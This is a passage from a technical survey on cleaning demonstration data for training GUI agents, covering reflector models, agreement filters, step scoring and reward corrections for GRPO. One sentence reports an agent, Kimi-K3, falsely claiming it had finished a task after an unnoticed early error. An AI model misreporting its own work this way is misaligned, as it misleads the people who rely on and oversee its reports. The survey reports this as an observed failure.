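For AgentNet, Wang and colleagues also used a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check each step. In this role, which they call the reflector, the model receives the screenshots from before and after the action, the action itself, and the reasoning it wrote for the step. It judges whether the step was correct and necessary. If the step was incorrect or redundant, the reflector explains why, and they don't train on the step. Otherwise, the reflector describes what changed on the screen.

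The same model also writes the reasoning that the agent will learn to produce before each action. Its input includes the goal and the earlier actions and verdicts. A red marker on the screenshot and an enlarged crop show where the annotator clicked. All this processing cost about $0.60 per task, compared with about $0.90 for the human annotation.

Applied to the address example, the reflector's criteria suggest these verdicts:

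| Step | Recorded action | What changes on the screen | Likely verdict | Used as a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click Account | The account menu opens | Correct | Yes |
| 2 | Click Wish list | The wish list opens, not the orders | Incorrect | No |
| 3 | Go back | The account menu returns | Correct | Yes |
| 4 | Click Orders | The list of orders opens | Correct | Yes |
| 5 | Open the order | The order page opens | Correct | Yes |
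| 6 | Scroll down | The Edit address button disappears | Redundant | No |
| 7 | Scroll up | The button comes back | Correct or redundant | Probably |
| 8 | Click Edit address | The address form opens | Correct | Yes |

Step 7 is a borderline case, because the scroll is valid on its own but steps 6 and 7 together achieve nothing.

Ignoring steps 2 and 6 removes both contradictions from the recording. The account menu then has one reference action, Orders, and the top of the order page has one, Edit address. The mistake in step 2 may still be useful, because the model that writes the reasoning for step 3 receives the verdict on step 2 and can explain that the wish list is the wrong page and that the agent should go back.

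### Checking whether a model would do the same

Another test, which takes fewer resources, checks whether another model would take the recorded action. Yang and colleagues used it for GUI-Libra, on human recordings of phone and web tasks from seven public datasets. They first removed incomplete recordings, very short and very long ones, and steps that combined several actions, which left 170,000 steps from 19,000 recordings.

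A model then wrote reasoning for each step and described the element that the click was aimed at. It could depart from the recorded action if it had a good reason, but the click coordinates always came from the recording. Each step then had to pass two filters:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B predicts the action ten times, with some randomness. A prediction matches if it has the same action type and, for a click, lands near the recorded point. A step with fewer than three matches is out.
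2. Qwen3-VL-32B draws a box around the element in the description. The step stays only if the recorded click falls inside this box.

How strict the first filter is depends on how likely the model is to take the recorded action. If the ten predictions are independent, the chances are as follows:

| Probability that one prediction matches | Chance that the step stays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% |
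| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 95% |

This suits supervised fine-tuning, where the least likely mistakes have the largest effect on the model. With GRPO, more likely mistakes matter more, and one that the model makes 25% of the time gets through the filter about half the time. This assumes that the filtering model and the trained model tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible because both are Qwen models.

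The second filter can catch some of these slips. At step 2, the model writing the reasoning may infer that the annotator wanted the orders, and describe the target as the Orders item. The recorded click on Wish list then falls outside the box, so the filter removes the step. But if the model assumes the click was intended and describes the target as the wish list, the step passes.

The two filters removed 52% of the steps, leaving 81,000 from 9,000 recordings. Many of the discarded steps were probably fine, since the audits of AndroidControl found fault with only about a fifth of steps. When Leung and colleagues corrected AndroidControl, they also looked for disagreement between models and recordings, but only to choose items for review.

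Yang and colleagues used the cleaned steps for both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and the boxes from the second filter are the targets for their matching reward. Unlike GUI-Libra, the other methods for human recordings used their cleaned steps only for fine-tuning.

### Leaving a step in the history but not in the labels

Each recorded step plays two roles in training. It is the label for its own screen, and it is part of the history that the agent sees at later steps. A developer can remove it from the labels and still keep it in the history. For the click on Wish list at step 2, the options are:

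| Treatment of step 2 | Labels on the account menu | What the agent sees at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Wish list, later Orders | The wish list, with the slip in the history |
| Delete it completely | Orders | The wish list, with nothing to explain why it is open |
| Keep it only in the history | Orders | The wish list, with the slip in the history |
| Correct the label | Orders, twice | The wish list, with the slip in the history |

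Deleting steps 2 and 3 would avoid the unexplained wish list, but the agent would lose an example of going back from a wrong page.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes cleaning runs by another AI agent, not human recordings. The developers first discard failed runs. To find them, a vision-language model splits each task into an ordered list of subtasks, then goes through the run step by step and checks off the completed ones. The developers keep a run only if every subtask is complete. On a sample of 320 runs, the model's judgments agreed with human spot checks 94% of the time.

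A successful run can still contain stretches in which the agent repeats an action or a short group of actions because it is stuck or the page is slow. A program finds these stretches and removes them from the labels, because they would teach the model to keep repeating itself when nothing happens. It leaves them in the history as evidence that something has gone wrong. The step that breaks the loop, such as going back or trying another menu, remains a label, so the model learns this step with the failed attempts that made it necessary still in the history.

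People repeat actions too, for instance by clicking Edit address three times while the page loads, and the same rule would work on those recordings. But it would not improve the address example, because neither scrolling down and then up nor clicking Wish list and then Orders is a repetition.

Xiaomi's developers used the cleaned runs for supervised fine-tuning, but they could leave a step out of the labels just as easily with a matching reward. The training program would not sample actions at step 2, so the agent could not earn a reward for clicking Wish list there. At step 3, the agent would still see that click in its history and earn a reward for going back.

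#### Replacing the label

When Xiaomi's agent fails a task, an annotator replays the attempt, finds the first serious error, and supplies the right action with a short reason. That action becomes the label for that screen. Later errors usually follow from the first, so the annotator doesn't correct them one by one. The original error also stays in the history so that the agent can be trained to recover from the wrong page.

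To produce more such examples than people can write, a stronger model scores each step while the agent works. When the scores stay low for several steps, the stronger model takes over for a limited number of steps, corrects the task's course, and returns control to the agent.

In the address example, an annotator working this way would replace Wish list with Orders at step 2. Correcting the harmful label makes it useful, whereas removing it only prevents the harm. But each correction takes a person's time, and someone has to find the error first. Xiaomi's annotators know that something went wrong because the task failed. In the address recording the task succeeds, so an annotator couldn't tell from the outcome that two of the steps were poor.

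#### Outnumbering the human action

He, Jin and Liu kept the human action at each step of their 312 recordings and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest nine more, with reasoning. They then fine-tuned a model on all ten. They did this to make the training data more varied rather than cleaner, but it also reduces the influence of human slips. If all nine suggestions at step 2 click Orders, the human's click on Wish list is only one of ten labels, and a fine-tuned model that always takes its most likely action would click Orders.

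The fine-tuned model completed 36.0% of 141 Windows tasks. When trained on the human actions alone, it completed 17.2%, barely more than the 14.9% before training. The human-only version was trained on a tenth as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the human actions were bad.

He, Jin and Liu also had Claude carry out the same 312 tasks by itself, ten times each. A model trained on those runs completed 26.2% of the test tasks, about ten percentage points less than the model trained on Claude's suggestions at screens from the human recordings. They attribute the gap to errors that build up when Claude works alone, whereas each suggestion starts from a screen that a person reached. The screens in the human recordings may therefore have been more valuable than the actions.

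### Scoring every step

Judging a run as a whole can't remove its bad steps. The address recording and a direct four-step version would both pass a check for task completion. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for agents' own attempts by scoring each step of the successful runs.

They had OpenAI's computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each. GPT-4o judged which runs had succeeded, which left 13,338 of about 21,000. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then scored each step in four stages:

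1. It examines the recent screenshots and an enlarged view of the place where the agent acted.
2. It restates the action in plain language and judges whether the action helps with the task.
3. It proposes three other actions and imagines what each would lead to. If one of them is strictly better, the original action loses points.
4. It gives a score from 0 to 10, where 0 is an error that can't be undone or is certain to cause failure, 5 is partly correct or suboptimal, and 10 is clearly helpful with no better alternative.

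Only steps that score above 5 become labels. The others stay in the history, as in Xiaomi's method. In simplified form, the training loss is:

L = −Σ mₙ log π(yₙ | xₙ)

Here yₙ is the reasoning and action at step n. The context xₙ contains the task, all earlier actions with their reasoning, and the latest screenshots. The mask mₙ is 1 if the step scored above 5 and 0 otherwise, so a low-scoring step adds nothing to the loss at its own position.

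The third stage makes this method well suited to finding detours and needless exploration. He, Chawla and colleagues give the example of an agent that scrolls when the answer is already on the screen. Step 6 of the address example is the same mistake, because clicking Edit address is strictly better than scrolling away from it. A check limited to whether the action had its intended effect would pass the scroll, since the page did scroll down.

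Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs scored above 5. Running o4-mini on every step is expensive at scale, so He, Chawla and colleagues also trained a smaller model to reproduce its scores. They used the selected steps for supervised fine-tuning. One could use the same scores to choose which human steps become references for a matching reward, but the researchers did not test this.

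### Repairing the recording and keeping the action

Human recordings are expensive, so Tencent's developers try to repair a faulty one before they delete it. Their cleaning process, described in *UI-Mate*, begins with automatic checks of the format and of each action's details. A model then checks whether the person completed the task and whether each action fits the visible change on the screen.

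Most repairs involve screenshots. If a screenshot gives away the target, a program replaces it with an earlier frame. If it shows a half-loaded page, the program uses a later frame. The program can also search a short stretch of the original video for a better image. The new screenshot must pass the checks again. Recordings are discarded only if they are beyond repair or contaminated by the recording tool.

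These repairs correct software errors but leave the annotator's mistakes in place. At step 2, the annotator clicked Wish list and the wish list opened. The action matches the change on the screen, so the click could pass this check as an accurate record of a mistake. A second model then adds the reasoning behind each step but may not alter the action, so if the mistake gets this far, that model has to justify clicking Wish list.

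*UI-Mate* uses the repaired recordings for supervised fine-tuning and has no action-matching stage, so a mistake that remains after repair never becomes the reference for a matching reward.

### Judging demonstrations by the agents they produce

Robotics researchers have also used a trained policy's attempts at a task to identify bad human demonstrations. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Demo-SCORE, which trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it on the task many times. A classifier learns to distinguish the successful attempts from the failed ones, then scores the original demonstrations. The method removes those that resemble failed attempts and trains a new policy to imitate the rest.

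Training an agent on the demonstrations can reveal a risky habit that looks fine to a reviewer, such as typing without first clicking the text field. If the agent copies the habit and fails, reviewers can trace the failures to the recordings that contain the habit.

Unnecessary but harmless steps would be much harder to find this way. An agent that scrolls down and up before clicking Edit address still changes the address, so its attempts count as successes. The method also requires many attempts in a working environment, which matching rewards are meant to avoid.

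### How much does cleaning help?

Three projects compared agents trained with and without their cleaning step. All the gains in the table come from supervised fine-tuning.

| Project | Recordings | Test | Without cleaning (%) | With cleaning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebSTAR* | Agents' runs | Ten live websites | 29.9 | 39.6 | 9.7 |
| *WebSTAR*, 7B model | Agents' runs | Mind2Web-Live | 15.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
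| *WebSTAR*, 7B model | Agents' runs | Online-Mind2Web | 12.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| *WebSTAR*, 32B model | Agents' runs | Mind2Web-Live | 14.5 | 20.4 | 5.9 |
| *WebSTAR*, 32B model | Agents' runs | Online-Mind2Web | 14.5 | 23.8 | 9.3 |
| OpenCUA | Human | OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 11.5 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| GUI-Libra, 3B model | Human | AndroidControl, single steps | Not given | Not given | 4.5 |

*WebSTAR* has the best-controlled comparison of training with and without cleaning. Both versions of the agent learned from the same successful runs, and the only stated difference was that one used all 97,000 steps as labels while the other used just the 46,000 that scored well. The agent trained on the smaller set did better on all ten websites, by 1.9 to 19 points. With four tries at each task, cleaning also raised the 7B model's success rate on Mind2Web-Live from 25.0% to 38.6%.

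These gains are probably larger than cleaning human recordings would produce. More than half of the steps in the agents' runs were poor, compared with about a fifth in AndroidControl, so there was much more to remove. The agents probably also planned badly more often and misclicked less often than people do.

The OpenCUA result is weak evidence about removing steps, because the two versions also differed in their reasoning. The version without cleaning had short reasoning before each action, while the other had long reasoning that reflected on earlier mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent becoming better at correcting itself. Reasoning makes a big difference in their experiments. Fine-tuning on about 27,000 recordings without it gave a success rate of 4.4%, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a similar number with their full method. The gain of 3.8 points is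 also not far above the noise, since three runs of one of their later models under identical conditions ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

GUI-Libra tests the filtering of human recordings more directly. Filtering raised accuracy on single steps by 4.5 points, and by 6.3 points when one correct answer out of four was enough. It also removed about half the training data, so the gain did not come from more examples. But the test had only 398 steps, so 4.5 points is about 18 of them. Qwen3-VL-32B selected those steps and also ran one of the two training filters, which may have made the filtered training data more like the test.

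Yang and colleagues report a second gain from what they call filtering. For GRPO with a matching reward, accuracy rose by 0.5 points with one answer and 3.7 points with four. This filter only removed some early steps and phone tasks, so the gain comes from a better balance of examples, not from fewer human mistakes.

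## What can cleaning get wrong?

Cleaning can remove good steps and keep bad ones, partly because a recording shows what people did but not why. At step 6 of the address example, the annotator scrolls down the order page to look for a button that is already visible. A careful person might scroll down the same page to check that it is the right order before changing the address. The two recordings would be identical, although only the first scroll is needless.

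### Mistake or choice?

More recordings of the same person don't solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split behavior into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behavior. Each of these pairs fits the click on Wish list:

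- The annotator wanted the orders and clicked one row too high.
- The annotator wanted the wish list and acted perfectly.
- The annotator wanted to avoid the wish list and always does the opposite of what would help.
- The annotator wanted nothing and clicks Wish list on this screen by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If an explanation fits the behavior, its program can be run to produce that behavior, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. The last three explanations need only that description and a few extra lines. For example, the perfectly rational annotator gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they take and 0 for any other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than these,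 and the sensible one is probably longer because it has to describe the annotator's wants and errors separately.

A reward function under which the annotator is perfectly rational is, in effect, a reward for matching what the annotator did. To do better, a developer has to add an assumption about how people make mistakes, which can't be inferred from the recordings alone.

### The Boltzmann model

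A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The Boltzmann model, named after a formula from physics, expresses this as:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) measures how well action a serves the person's goal in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the person almost always takes the best action.

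Suppose the account menu has only three items, and Q is minus the number of actions needed to reach the address form. Clicking Orders leads there in three actions, including the click. Wish list takes five because it requires going back, and Log out takes seven.

| Item | Actions needed | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% | 98% |
| Wish list | 5 | 33% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
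| Log out | 7 | 33% | 9% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

An observer can use the model in reverse to infer the best choice from people's clicks. If most annotators click Orders, it is probably the best choice, and the other clicks are probably mistakes. This inference assumes that β is positive. The probabilities depend only on β times Q, so someone with the opposite goal and a negative β would behave in exactly the same way.

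The model does badly with mistakes that most people make. If 60 of 100 annotators scroll past a visible Edit address button and 40 click it, the model rates scrolling higher by ln(0.6/0.4)/β, which is 0.41 of an action at β = 1. The model also assumes that serious mistakes are rare, which is doubtful for misclicks. If Log out were directly above Orders, people would probably hit it about as often as they now hit Wish list.

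The model can estimate how likely it is that a scroll was a check, but the estimate depends heavily on β. Suppose one annotator in ten wants to check the order before editing it, and scrolling first is worth two actions more to that annotator than clicking the button immediately. For the other nine, scrolling wastes two actions. At β = 1, the model predicts that 88% of the checkers and 12% of the others will scroll, so 45% of all scrolls are checks. At β = 0.5, only 23% of scrolls are checks.

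### How much does the instruction settle?

A written instruction makes the problem much easier. If the task is to change a delivery address and the annotator was trying to do it, we can rule out that they just wanted to see the wish list. The remaining question is mostly about the shop's website rather than what the annotator intended.

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, defines a step as correct if it raises the probability of completing the task, incorrect if it lowers that probability, and redundant if it leaves it unchanged. By this definition, scrolling through the order is redundant if the annotator already knows it is the right one, but correct if checking could prevent a change to the wrong order.

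The instruction doesn't show how sure the annotator was, or how carefully they were supposed to work. The Youtu-Agent Team found redundant actions considerably harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, even with the instruction and the whole run available. The team largely left redundant actions out, both for this reason and because they do less harm.

An instruction is also weaker evidence of what the annotator intended if someone rewrote it to fit the recording, as some of the cleaning methods do. Rewriting is reasonable when an annotator misread the task. But rewriting every instruction to match its recording would make every demonstration look flawless, which again assumes a perfectly rational annotator. Descriptions that annotators write before each action, as in AndroidControl, are more useful. "Scroll down to check the items" and "scroll down to find the edit button" give different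 reasons for the same scroll.

### Filters that remove the better step

Agreement filters keep or drop a step based on whether a model would take the same action, so they don't require judging the annotator's intent. In GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues drop a step if fewer than three of a model's ten predictions match the recording. This rule would remove a correct keyboard shortcut that the model predicts only twice and keep an annotator's mistake that the model repeats four times.

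A made-up set of 100 steps shows what this does to the data. The last column follows from the binomial distribution, assuming independent predictions.

| Kind of step | Steps before | Chance that one prediction matches | Expected steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and usual | 60 | 90% | 60.0 |
| Correct but unusual | 20 | 20% | 6.4 |
| Mistake the model rarely makes | 12 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Mistake the model often makes | 8 | 40% | 6.7 |

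The filter reduces the share of mistakes from 20% to about 9%, but it also removes two thirds of the unusual correct steps. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones the model often makes, which are the most harmful kind with GRPO.

The lost steps are also among the most useful for GRPO. If the trained model takes the right action 20% of the time, at least one of eight samples will match in 83% of groups, so training can reinforce that action. A step the model always gets right passes the filter easily, but the model learns nothing from it.

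Yang and colleagues don't report how many correct steps their two filters removed, but their totals give a rough lower bound. Together, the filters cut 170,000 steps to 81,000, removing 89,000. If 20% of the original steps were flawed, as in AndroidControl, at most 34,000 of the removed steps were flawed and at least 55,000 were correct, or about 40% of all the correct steps. If 35% were flawed, the filters still removed at least about 27% of the correct steps. The AndroidControl rate may not hold for the other six datasets, and these estimates don't show how many of the lost steps were unusual.

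People could measure cleaning errors directly by reviewing a random sample of the rejected steps. The higher test scores after filtering can't replace this review, because they show only that the benefits outweighed the losses on those tests. The check on the AndroidControl test items may also have removed unusual steps from the test set.

### How accurately do models judge single steps?

A model that judges each step could in principle approve an unusual action that it wouldn't have taken itself. *CUARewardBench* tests this on 346 steps from agents' attempts at desktop tasks. People had labeled 182 of the steps good and 164 bad. The Youtu-Agent Team chose good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable, which are the cases where an agreement filter would be most likely to fail.

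One of the prompts in the test is a simplified version of the one that Wang and colleagues used for OpenCUA's reflector, the model that checks each recorded step. The results for this prompt were:

| Judge | Good steps approved (%) | Bad steps rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.8 | 41.5 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.0 | 34.8 | 60.1 |
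| GUI-Owl-7B | 67.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.4 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 89.0 | 44.5 | 67.9 |

The weakest judge did no better than approving every step, which would have given an accuracy of 52.6%. The best judge, GLM-4.5V, still approved more than half of the bad steps.

If GLM-4.5V judged 1,000 recorded steps at these rates and 200 of them were flawed, it would keep 712 good steps and 111 flawed ones. The share of flawed steps would fall only from 20% to 13.5%, and half of the steps it removed would be good.

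OpenCUA's reflector was probably more accurate than this. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the benchmark didn't test, and most recorded steps are easier to judge than the benchmark's. A misclick that opens the wrong page is also more obvious than an agent's plausible but bad decision. But the reflector also has to find redundant steps, which the benchmark mostly leaves out.

Part of the problem is that the reflector's prompt shows the run only up to the current step, so an action that causes trouble later can look fine. The test also included a prompt that shows the whole run. This prompt made GLM-4.5V stricter, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.9%. The model rejected 67.7% of the bad steps but approved only 66.1% of the good ones.

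Combining judges has a similar drawback. The Youtu-Agent Team used two models and two prompts to make three judges, and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Of the steps that all three approved, 81.7% were good. This rule let through only about 20 of the 164 bad steps, but it kept only 89 of the 182 good ones. The team didn't use these verdicts to train an agent, and warns that the rule might systematically discard valuable examples.

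Newer judges appear to do much better. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one model to judge whether a step fits a sensible plan and another to judge whether it was carried out correctly. The models agreed with human annotators 88.7% and 90.6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because agreement depends on which steps are in the sample. For example, if annotators label nine out of ten steps as good, a judge that approves every step will agree with them 90% of the time.

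### Are recorded errors worth keeping?

Wang and colleagues kept the errors in AgentNet because identified errors can teach an agent to notice and repair its own. The step back from the wish list might teach this. But if the reflector misses the mistaken click on Wish list, the click remains a label, and the reasoning for the next step may treat it as correct.

There is good evidence that examples of recovery help. In CUA-Recovery, Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed attempts at long desktop tasks without telling them that anything was wrong. They fine-tuned one model on 8,577 recoveries from such failures. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on a similar amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks.

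| Training | Inherited errors noticed (%) | Tasks completed from a fresh start, best of three tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Successful attempts | 23.6 | 13.8 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 24.5 |

A second model wrote the recovery when the first couldn't, so some of the gain may come from the second model's skill. The recoveries were also from agents' errors, and people's errors differ in how long they stay hidden.

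The median agent error became visible 17 steps after it was made, and 78% took at least three steps. In one case, the agent Kimi-K3 failed to open a restaurant order history at step 3 and carried on. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. By contrast, Hu and colleagues estimate that errors in a sample of 100 AgentNet recordings became visible within one step. Bu and colleagues also found that most errors in AgentNet and two other training sets were visible immediately.

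The real difference is probably smaller, because AgentNet's reflector can't find errors that surface later. The two samples also contain different kinds of errors. The agents' errors come from failed attempts, and Hu and colleagues counted only errors that the agent did not undo. This excludes quickly repaired errors like the one at step 3. People's errors come from recordings that annotators submitted as finished tasks, so errors that ruined the task are probably rare.

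Bu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to recover from mistakes by training on people's errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of 100,000 steps. In three of the sets, 10% of the steps involved reflecting on an error. They then measured whether the model noticed errors when it took over a failing attempt, whether it then completed the task, and how often it completed ordinary OSWorld tasks.

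| Ordinary steps from | Reflections on errors by | Errors noticed (%) | Tasks completed after an error (%) | OSWorld tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| AgentNet | People | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| AgentNet | Agents | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Agents | Agents | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Reflections on agents' errors raised the OSWorld score by 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for reflections on people's errors, which could be noise. This fits the idea that an agent learns more from errors like its own. But the kind of error may not explain the whole gap, because Bu and colleagues also generated and checked their recoveries differently from AgentNet's.

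OpenCUA-72B, which Wang and colleagues trained partly on demonstrations with identified human errors, also did poorly on Hu and colleagues' test. It noticed 14% to 26% of the errors in its own failed attempts. Even with three tries, it completed at most 0.9% of the tasks it resumed. These tasks were very hard for it, since it completed only 5.1% of the shorter tasks they were built from. On average, the six tested agents succeeded only slightly more often when they noticed the error (15.6% of runs) than when they didn't (12.2%).

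A developer who has found the slip at step 2 can still keep the step back from it as a label without extra work. There is much less reason to collect careless recordings to teach recovery. Even with agents' own errors, more examples are not always better. Bu and colleagues got their best OSWorld result, 21.4%, when reflections made up 10% of the training steps. At 30%, the score fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflections. They attribute the drop to the model reflecting when it doesn't help.

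## Can the reward be made to tolerate flawed recordings?

Cleaning misses some mistakes and removes some good steps, so several groups have changed the training instead. Changes that keep the recorded action as the only reference can reduce the harm from false negatives, but they still reward recorded mistakes such as the click on Wish list. Adding other references, or having a model judge each action, can reverse that reward, but the outcome then depends on how good that model is.

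### Penalizing misses less

Yang and colleagues made two changes to GRPO for GUI-Libra, both because a miss may be a valid action that nobody recorded. One of them shrinks the penalty for a miss when few samples match. If p is the share of the group that matches the recording, they multiply every negative advantage by

λ = min(λ₀ + κ · p, 1)

and leave positive advantages alone. The number λ₀ sets the starting level, and κ sets how fast λ changes as more samples match. A policy that rarely takes the recorded action may often be taking other valid ones. Once it takes the recorded action most of the time, a miss is more likely to be a real error, so the penalty returns to full size.

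Their settings for λ₀ and κ differ by model and give these multipliers:

| Model | λ₀ | κ | 1 of 8 matches | 2 of 8 match | 7 of 8 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 4B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 7B | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 8B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The 7B model's settings do the opposite of the stated idea, shrinking the penalty only when nearly all samples match.

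At step 2 of the address example, two of eight samples copy the slip and get +1.73, while the six correct clicks on Orders get −0.58. Halving the penalty would move Orders to −0.29, but the slip would keep its +1.73. The method would still reward clicks that match the recording and penalize those that don't, even though the recorded click is the mistake at this step.

If Wish list and Orders are the only two choices, halving the penalty also reduces the overall push toward Wish list by only 12.5%. When few samples match, most of the push comes from their large positive advantage. The actual 4B settings would move Orders only to −0.51 and cut the push by about 3%. The other three models would train on this group as before.

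The scaling helped the 4B model in tests. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks in an emulator, the model completed 42.6% of tasks with scaling and 39.1% without it. On WebArena-Lite-v2, it completed 24.4% with scaling and 22.2% without. But AndroidWorld has only 115 usable tasks, so the gain there is four tasks. Yang and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings.

They also tried multiplying all penalties by a constant. The 3B model completed 19.1% of AndroidWorld tasks with a constant of 0.75 and 20.0% with 0.9, against 25.2% for the version they label adaptive. However, the adaptive version's scores are identical to those of a run in another comparison that seems to have used no scaling. If so, the result shows that reducing all penalties by a constant factor is worse than not reducing them, but it doesn't show that adaptive scaling is better than constant scaling.

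### Staying close to the starting policy

The other change in GUI-Libra is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, here the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The training objective subtracts β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the current policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. Many developers leave this penalty out, but Yang and colleagues found that a small one helps:

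| β (3B model) | AndroidControl steps, one try (%) | AndroidControl steps, best of four (%) | AndroidWorld tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

The best setting again solves only four more AndroidWorld tasks than training with no penalty. The training curves are stronger evidence for the penalty. The matching reward rose by about the same amount with and without it, but without it the policy's answers became much less varied, and its test scores eventually fell while the training reward kept rising.

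The penalty also made offline step accuracy a better predictor of online success. Across saved versions of the 3B and 7B models, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. Mixing two model sizes may inflate both correlations, because larger models tend to do better on both measures.

#### A bound on online success

Yang and colleagues explain this result with a lower bound:

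online success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps in a task. M is the offline step accuracy, and η is the average probability that the agent takes a valid action other than the recorded one. C measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. It is the largest ratio, across all screens and step numbers, between the probability that the agent is on a screen at that step and the screen's share of the recorded data.

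The proof assumes that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The chance of failure is therefore at most the chance of an invalid action at each step, summed over all H steps. On recorded screens, the chance of an invalid action averages 1 − M − η. On the screens the agent visits, it is at most C times as high.

Suppose H is 10, C is 1, M is 90% and η is 8%. The agent then takes an invalid action on 2% of steps, and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 80%. If C is 2, the guaranteed rate falls to 60%.

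In practice the bound is too loose to predict a success rate. If an agent exactly follows a recording with five different screens, its first step is always on the first screen, which makes up only a fifth of the recording, so C is already 5. With H also 5, the bound guarantees nothing unless invalid actions make up less than 4% of steps. The bound is more useful for showing what can go wrong. M can rise while the agent reaches more unfamiliar screens, or while it merely switches from one valid action to another.

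In theory, the KL penalty limits both problems. If the KL divergence is at most ε on every screen, η can't exceed √(ε/2) plus the average probability that the starting policy departs from the recording, and C can rise by at most H · √(2ε)/ρ, where ρ is the share of the rarest recorded screen. The limit on C's rise is also very loose. With 40,000 different screens, 10 steps and an ε of 0.01, it is more than 50,000.

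#### What happens with a wrong reference

The bound assumes that every recorded action is valid. If some aren't, M counts copied mistakes as correct steps. Suppose five of the 90 percentage points in the example come from copied mistakes. Invalid actions then make up 7% of the agent's steps instead of 2%, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 80% to 30%, although the offline score is unchanged.

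The KL penalty doesn't correct this, because fine-tuning has already fitted the starting policy to the same recordings. If the fine-tuned model scrolls past a visible Edit address button, as most annotators did, the penalty makes it harder to train the policy to stop scrolling.

The penalty is also too weak to keep out a slip that the starting policy rarely makes. For a fixed reward r, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). In GUI-Libra, a match scores 1.0 and a miss scores 0.1. Even at the largest tested β of 0.05, the odds of Wish list over Orders would eventually grow by a factor of e¹⁸, or about 66 million, so a slip that started at 1% would end up close to 100%.

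Real training stops long before this point. The penalty probably helps mostly where the matching reward gives no signal, such as in groups where all eight samples score the same. There it can keep updates on other screens from shifting the policy. This would preserve good behavior that the recordings don't contradict, but also any habits fine-tuning had already taught.

### Correcting for known error rates

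If a developer knows how often the reward is wrong, it seems possible to correct for this directly. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do so for rewards of 0 or 1. They replace the observed reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

where FP is the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate. A bad answer earns the reward with probability FP, so its corrected reward averages 0. A good answer earns it with probability 1 − FN, so its corrected reward averages 1. The denominator is J, the gap between a good answer's chance of reward and a bad one's.

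This correction alone does nothing in standard GRPO, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing the results by another constant leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the spread of the rewards would have been without errors, and divide by that. The reward correction is enough for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the spread.

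They estimate the two rates on a held-out fifth of the data. Half of these examples have correct answers, and the other half have answers they spoiled by changing numbers or adding bugs. They then count how often a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers, accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one.

The results below are for Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems and programming tasks:

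| Task | Trained model | Reward model | Without correction (%) | With correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
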